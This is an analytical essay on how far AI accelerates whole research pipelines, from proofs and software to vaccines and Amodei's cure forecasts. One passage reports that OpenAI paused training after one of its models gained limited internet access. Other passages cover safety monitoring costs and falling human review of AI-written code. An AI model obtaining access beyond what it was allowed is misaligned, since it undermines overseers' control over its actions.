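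Programmers usually rely on a weaker check: they run a program on examples, which can miss errors in cases nobody tried. Formal verification proves that a program has a certain property in every case the proof covers. It used to be very slow. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. The two efforts aren't directly comparable, because some of Claude's proofs cover much less. One shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size.

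### Mathematics

The best AI score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that some mathematicians were already using AI to find and prove new results in a day that would once have taken weeks or months.

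The speed-up is easiest to estimate for Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had written out the whole proof in a form a computer could check. Mathematicians expected this to take several years, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic reports that Claude did it in 11 days, largely on its own, writing 13 million lines of Lean code and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. If people would have needed five years, Claude was about 165 times as fast. An earlier attempt failed, and Claude succeeded only after researchers gave it a tool that helped its agents choose their next steps.

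AI has also found proofs that people had not. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. It put the cost at under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. If it solved one in ten, each solution would cost up to $20,000, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's annual salary.

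On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is as hard to improve even slightly on a standard method's approximate answers as it is to solve some of the hardest problems in computing. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a version that Lean can check.

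He also wrote that hardly anyone understood the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help, and had to ask OpenAI's model Astra to piece together claims scattered through it. Anyone who only needs to know that the conjecture is true can use the result at once, but mathematicians who want to adapt its methods have to understand the ideas first. AI may speed that up too.

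Results without a Lean version take longer to check. Fortnow notes in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that the October results were at different stages of verification. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day and corrected 14 others because of sign errors.

Competition from AI has also shown that mathematicians can publish much faster. Dor Minzer of MIT had spent seven years on problems related to the conjecture, and he and two students had proved an important weaker result. They were still writing it up, which can take months for a proof this complex, when Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. Three days later they posted a 95-page paper, noting on its first page that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not yet what they wanted. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique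 Games’ Proof* (2026) also describes the rush. Most of the planned writing time was evidently for making the proof easier to read, and other mathematicians could start checking it before that was done.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

Software is the best-measured digital pipeline. Programmers save their changes in bundles called commits, then submit a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and add them to the main program. Eventually someone packages the program as a release for users.

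Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how far AI's effect carried through these stages. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because current developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. They then compared how each pair's work changed. For developers using all three kinds of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the gains shrank at every stage:

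| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that this pattern would fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between one stage's output and human effort at the next. If the next stage depended equally on the two, unlimited code would raise its output by only 26%.

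The extra releases may not have led to more use either. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but their total use in the first three months did not. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and accounted for other trends by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group.

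Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise was a company-wide trend that AI may not have caused. The main estimate is that AI raised pull requests per developer by 46%, mostly through gains that grew as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%. Neither was clearly different from zero, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows over time.

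The company could have ended up with a long queue for review. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. Instead, it let software do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
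| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Developers did not undo a larger share of the changes, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. But He and colleagues did not measure unnoticed bugs or how hard the new code would be to maintain.

The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Pull requests increased even more on GitHub than at the company. The much smaller 30% figure is for releases, which He and colleagues did not count. The company had also relieved its review bottleneck, and it paid for AI tools without limits.

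The GitHub figures cover only public projects, and an occasional contributor who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who doubles a large output. The release figure comes from the minority of developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before they adopted AI. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, so 30% more releases could mean more than 30% more useful software.

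### Does computing power limit AI research?

AI researchers write a lot of code, but they often have to train a model to test an idea. A small experiment may finish in hours, while a full training run for a leading model can take months. Suppose a company spends two months on ideas and code, three on training and one on safety tests. If the ideas and code took no time, the total would fall from six months to four, a 1.5-fold speed-up.

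How much computing power limits research depends on whether extra thinking can replace it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The estimate was about 2.6 when the paper counted all research computing equally, but about zero when it measured computing relative to the size of the leading models, on the assumption that useful experiments have to grow with them.

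These estimates have very different implications. Suppose that AI gives a company 100 times as much research labour, the number of chips stays the same, and the two inputs have equal weight:

| Elasticity | Research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.6 | 36 times |

Growiec and colleagues estimate 0.7 to 0.8 for American research in general, which would put the gain in the middle of this range, but AI companies may differ. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 doesn't settle the question either, because it measures how well AI's output replaces human effort, with no limit on computing.

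A serious objection to all these estimates is that they come from periods when research staff and equipment grew roughly together. No company has had 100 times as many researchers for the same number of chips, so nobody has seen what that many researchers would do. They might design experiments more carefully, stop bad ones sooner, or find ways to train models with less computing. If they halved the computing that each experiment needed, the same chips could run twice as many experiments.

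There are also reasons to expect less. Experiments on small models take little compute, but some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, so the predictive validity of these experiments matters as much as it does for animal tests. AI systems that do research also need chips. If a company used half of its chips to run them, only half would be left for experiments.

A fixed supply of chips probably limits AI research without stopping it, and the limit should loosen if researchers keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments.

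Safety work can also become the bottleneck. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any run that trains a leading model by reinforcement learning (trial and error). OpenAI also scrapped a new model's release that month, according to the headline of the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, described an 11-day pause in training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. The company now requires a review before staff can use a new model and another before release, and it acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

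An 11-day pause matters little in a six-month project, but scrapping a finished model can waste much of the project. Safety checks also use computing power. A headline in The Next Web reads *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If monitoring added 20% to the computing every experiment needs, a company with a fixed number of chips could run about a sixth fewer experiments.

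Human review of AI research code may be declining, as it did at He and colleagues' company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that hardly changed after 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, although the gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. Among "fleet operators", a group with heavier signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Skipping review saves time but makes mistakes easier to miss.

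### From a chip design to a chip

Chip designers work almost entirely on computers until they send the finished design to a factory. There, machines build the chip layer by layer, which often takes three months or more for an advanced design. The company then has to package and test the first samples. If it finds an error that it can't work around, it has to correct the design and send it to the factory again.

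Take an invented project with 12 months of design and checking, and five months in the factory and test laboratory. The first version has an error, which takes a month to fix and requires another five months of manufacturing and testing:

| Change | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 months | 1 |
| No error in the first version | 17 months | 1.4 |
| Design and fixes ten times as fast | 11.3 months | 2.0 |
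| Both | 6.2 months | 3.7 |

Design takes over half the time here, so speeding it up helps much more than it does for most drugs. But once design is ten times as fast, eliminating the error nearly halves the remaining time. A company might therefore do better to use some of its faster design tools for extra simulation and checking than to send the design to the factory as early as possible.

### From a broken code to a safe one

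Cryptographic weaknesses can be found entirely on computers, but replacing the affected algorithms takes more than computer work. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, so suitable replacements already exist, but the two companies don't expect to finish switching to them until the first half of 2027.

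Most organisations will probably take longer. NIST, which sets the US standards, began looking for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. It then proposed allowing some of the older methods until 2035. SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, shows how long old cryptography can stay in use. Researchers published a serious weakness in 2005 and demonstrated a practical attack in 2017, but NIST's deadline for retiring it is the end of 2030.

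Faster discovery can increase the danger during such a delay, because attackers may learn of a weakness long before everyone has removed it. That is a good reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their methods. A browser maker can send out new software within weeks, but an organisation first has to find every system that uses the old cryptography and make sure the systems it communicates with can use the new kind. Some devices can't accept the new software, so they will keep the old cryptography until someone replaces them.

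## When has a whole pipeline been shortened?

COVID-19 vaccines are the clearest example of a whole pipeline getting shorter. A new vaccine typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and the previous record, for mumps, was about five years, according to *A Review of the Progress and Challenges of Developing a Vaccine*. Several COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year.

### From genetic sequence to vaccine in 343 days

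The US company Moderna developed its vaccine with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The vaccine contains mRNA, a molecule that gets the body's cells to make one of the virus's proteins, so that the immune system learns to recognise it.

| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the NIH settle the design | 3 |
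| 16 March | First volunteer gets a dose | 66 |
| 27 July | Phase III begins | 199 |
| 16 November | First Phase III result | 311 |
| 18 December | US regulators authorise emergency use | 343 |

(Accounts of when the sequence came out differ by a day or two.)

Design took three of the 343 days, less than 1%. Moderna needed only the virus's genetic sequence, whereas traditional methods require growing the virus in a high-security laboratory, according to *Navigating the Quagmire*. But if design had taken a month, the vaccine would have arrived only about four weeks later. Most of the time, 277 days, came after the first volunteer's dose.

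Earlier research saved much more time than fast design. The exploratory stage of a vaccine usually takes two to five years, according to *Preparing for COVID-19 exit strategies*. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* explains that researchers already knew which protein to target from work on two related viruses, SARS and MERS. Others had spent decades learning to get mRNA into cells. The 343 days exclude this earlier work, so comparing them with 10 to 15 years exaggerates the speed-up.

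Developers also ran stages at the same time. Moderna started Phase III while still following its Phase II volunteers. It went from its first volunteer to Phase III in just over four months, compared with four years for Phases I and II in Paul's model of drug development.

Phase III then went quickly because so many people were catching the virus. A vaccine trial can report once enough volunteers have fallen ill, and with an effective vaccine nearly all of them are in the placebo group:

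months needed ≈ cases needed / (people on placebo × share who fall ill each month)

Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people in its Covid-19 vaccine trial in three months, and half got the placebo. Its first result was based on 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. If 3 in 1,000 people fall ill each month, 15,000 people produce 90 cases in two months. At a tenth of that rate, they would take 20 months. A higher infection rate could not have shortened the trial much further, because US regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose.

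Early manufacturing allowed vaccination to start within days of authorisation, though it did not bring authorisation forward. The US government's Operation Warp Speed paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It aimed to have 300 million doses by January 2021, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, but the US had distributed only about 50 million by the end of that month.

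Manufacturing could have been faster still. *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine* estimates that with today's methods and factories on standby, a billion doses of Oxford University's vaccine could have been ready by the end of May 2020. The billionth dose actually came in July 2021. But the vaccine's Phase III results did not arrive until November 2020, so a stockpile finished in May would have sat in storage for almost six months.

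### When overlap pays

With overlap, a company wastes money on projects that then fail. Take a drug entering Phase II, with times and costs from Paul's model. Mahlich, Bartol and Dheban (2021), in *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis*, use DiMasi's success rates of 35.5% for Phase II, 62% for Phase III and 90% for regulatory review. At those rates, about 20% of the drugs reach the market:

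| Phase III starts | Start of Phase II to launch | Expected cost per drug tested | Cost per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Phase II | 6.5 years | $102 million | $513 million |
| A year before Phase II ends | 5.5 years | $141 million | $708 million |
| At the same time as Phase II | 4 years | $199 million | $1,000 million |

(These figures leave out interest and earlier stages. They assume that the company spends evenly on Phase III and stops it if Phase II fails.)

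Each year saved adds about $195 million to the cost of a launched drug. The general formula is:

extra cost per launch = K × (1 − p) / (p × q)

K is the money spent on the later stage before the earlier stage's results are known, which is $60 million a year here. p is the chance that the earlier stage succeeds, and q is the chance that the project then gets through everything else. Overlapping the stages is worthwhile if launching earlier is worth more than the extra cost. If p were 80% instead of 35.5%, each year saved would cost $27 million, so overlap is cheapest after a stage that projects rarely fail.

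A year of extra sales of a popular drug can be worth far more than $195 million, but waiting for Phase II also shows companies which dose to use and which patients to enrol. If starting without that information cut Phase III's success rate from 62% to 55%, 11% fewer drugs would reach the market, and more patients would take drugs that don't work.

In a pandemic, manufacturing a vaccine before its trials finish can be worthwhile even if the vaccine will probably fail. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on doses of a vaccine that has a one-in-ten chance of working. It breaks even if having working doses a month sooner is worth $9 billion, which is a small sum compared with the losses when a disease has shut down much of the world economy.

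Governments also backed several vaccines at once. If six vaccines each have a 30% chance of working, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one works is 88%. *SARS-CoV-2* reports that developers had 321 candidates in September 2020, but only 40 had reached human trials by October, 11 of them in Phase III.

### A stalled vaccine and an early submarine

Fast design helped much less with a vaccine against Zika, a virus that can cause birth defects. In 2003 NIH researchers took 20 months to go from choosing a genetic sequence to injecting the first volunteer with a SARS vaccine. For Zika, in 2016, they took about three and a half months. They began a larger trial in 2017, but the epidemic had faded. Too few volunteers caught Zika to show whether the vaccine worked, and it never reached the market.

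Outside medicine, the US Navy got its Polaris missile, which submarines fire from underwater, to sea more than two years early. The Navy had planned to have the missile ready in 1963 but moved the date forward after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. While engineers were still developing the missile, shipbuilders took an attack submarine already under construction and added a section for 16 missiles. The submarine went on its first patrol in November 1960. The Navy saved part of the time by accepting a shorter range for the first version of the missile.

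### Why AI might speed up every stage

AlphaFold sped up one task, but AI that helps at every stage would not face the same ceiling from Amdahl's law. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that it is a mistake to picture AI only as a tool for analysing data. He imagined millions of copies of a "virtual biologist" that would choose experiments, run laboratory robots or direct human staff, and invent new methods.

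*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders say its AI has cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". If a drug has three trials and each report had delayed it by three months, this would save nine months out of ten years. *Media Monitor* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Pfizer's chief scientist said the company already used AI "for everything", including summaries of safety reports from 140 countries. A large drug company also uses Anthropic's AI to predict whether trials will succeed, according to *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026).

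Amodei's most important claim about trials is that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. If AI found drugs with large benefits, trials could be smaller and approval easier.

AI could help plan the trials too. An adaptive trial lets researchers change its size or focus partway through, under rules they set in advance. Mahlich and colleagues, two of whom worked for the drug company Janssen, assume that this would raise Phase III's success rate from 62% to 80%, and calculate that the increase would cut the cost of a new drug by 14%.

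The optimists' best answer to Amdahl's law is that people and AI systems can shift their effort to whichever step is slowest. Amodei expects biology to hold AI back at first, and AI to then find ways around many of the obstacles, for example by replacing an animal study with a cell test. The COVID-19 vaccines show that people can shift their effort this way when they have enough money and a strong enough reason.

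### Amodei's forecast

In the 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He counted those 5 to 10 years from the point when AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks, which he thought could happen as early as 2026.

He based the tenfold speed-up on how discoveries happen. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of biology's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than slow experiments. Many also seem to have come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Hindsight may exaggerate the delay, since an idea that worked looks more obvious than those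 that didn't.

Amodei doubted that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because biological processes in cells and animals run at a fixed speed and many experiments depend on earlier ones.

His treatment of the COVID-19 vaccines is less careful. He wrote that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and arguably should have taken about two. Nine months is roughly the time from Moderna's first volunteer to authorisation. Moderna's two doses are four weeks apart, so two months would have left only about a month to see whether fully vaccinated people fell ill. Regulators could instead have relied on antibody levels or on trials that deliberately infected volunteers, but they would have known much less about safety.

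Amodei has since made both more modest and bolder statements. In August 2026 he wrote that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises and that most people found talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, according to Constantin's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (2026). In September he said that curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years was possible if AI could help at every stage of biomedical research, according to 界面新闻's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026).

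In November, in a video for investors in Anthropic's share offering, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". This goes further than the essay, where he expected some rare cancers to persist and promised only "improved treatment" for heart disease. He also had a financial interest in sounding optimistic.

### What more computing can't supply

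Many doctors and drug makers rejected the November forecast. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible, as did the cardiologist Eric Topol, who is otherwise very optimistic about AI in medicine. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects many of the replies. Eli Lilly's chief executive, Dave Ricks, wrote that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that takes longest. He expects steady, incremental progress.

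The dates support the critics unless trials become much faster. IQVIA reports that clinical development takes ten years, so a drug that entered trials in November 2026 would reach patients just as Amodei's decade ended. Newsroom America gives seven years for human testing, in which case cures would have to enter trials by late 2029. Amodei, however, allows about one year from start to finish for a drug that works very well.

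Whether a cancer or Alzheimer's drug could match that pace depends partly on the disease. Researchers can show within weeks that a vaccine prevents infection. Showing directly that patients stay free of cancer for five years takes at least five years, though an early marker might predict it. Alzheimer's develops over many years, so a prevention trial may have to run for a long time before symptoms appear in the placebo group.

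The number of volunteers is also limited. Eleven vaccine trials the size of Moderna's would need 330,000 people, which is feasible for a disease that threatens everyone but not for a rare cancer. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates, their trials would need to recruit from the same patients. Laboratories and factories also take time to build. Anthropic has opened a biology laboratory where it wants AI agents to work with the equipment, but it plans to stay out of clinical trials, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Built Its Reputation On AI Software* (2026).

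Speed can also reduce public trust. In a Pew survey in September 2020, about three-quarters of US adults worried more that regulators would approve a COVID-19 vaccine too fast than too slowly. People who distrust both AI and drug companies might be even less willing to join a shortened trial or take the resulting drug.

### Which observations would settle it?

The two sides expect different results, and some should be visible well before the decade is over:

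| Measure | If AI shortens whole pipelines | If trials remain the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Phase II success rate | Rises well above the usual third | Stays near a third |
| Enrolment and gaps between trials | Get shorter even as more drugs enter trials | Stay the same or grow |
| Evidence regulators require | More early markers and laboratory models in place of long studies | Much the same as now |
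| First human dose to approval | Falls well below ten years for many diseases | Falls only for a few exceptional drugs |

Phase II results should come first, but the 2024 count included only ten drugs that had finished that phase. Researchers would need about 70 to have a good chance of telling a true success rate of 50% from the usual 34%.

Early approval times could mislead people. The first AI-designed drugs to win approval will tend to be the ones with the quickest trials, so the average approval time will look shorter than it really is. A fair comparison would follow every drug that entered trials in a given year, including those that failed or are still being tested.
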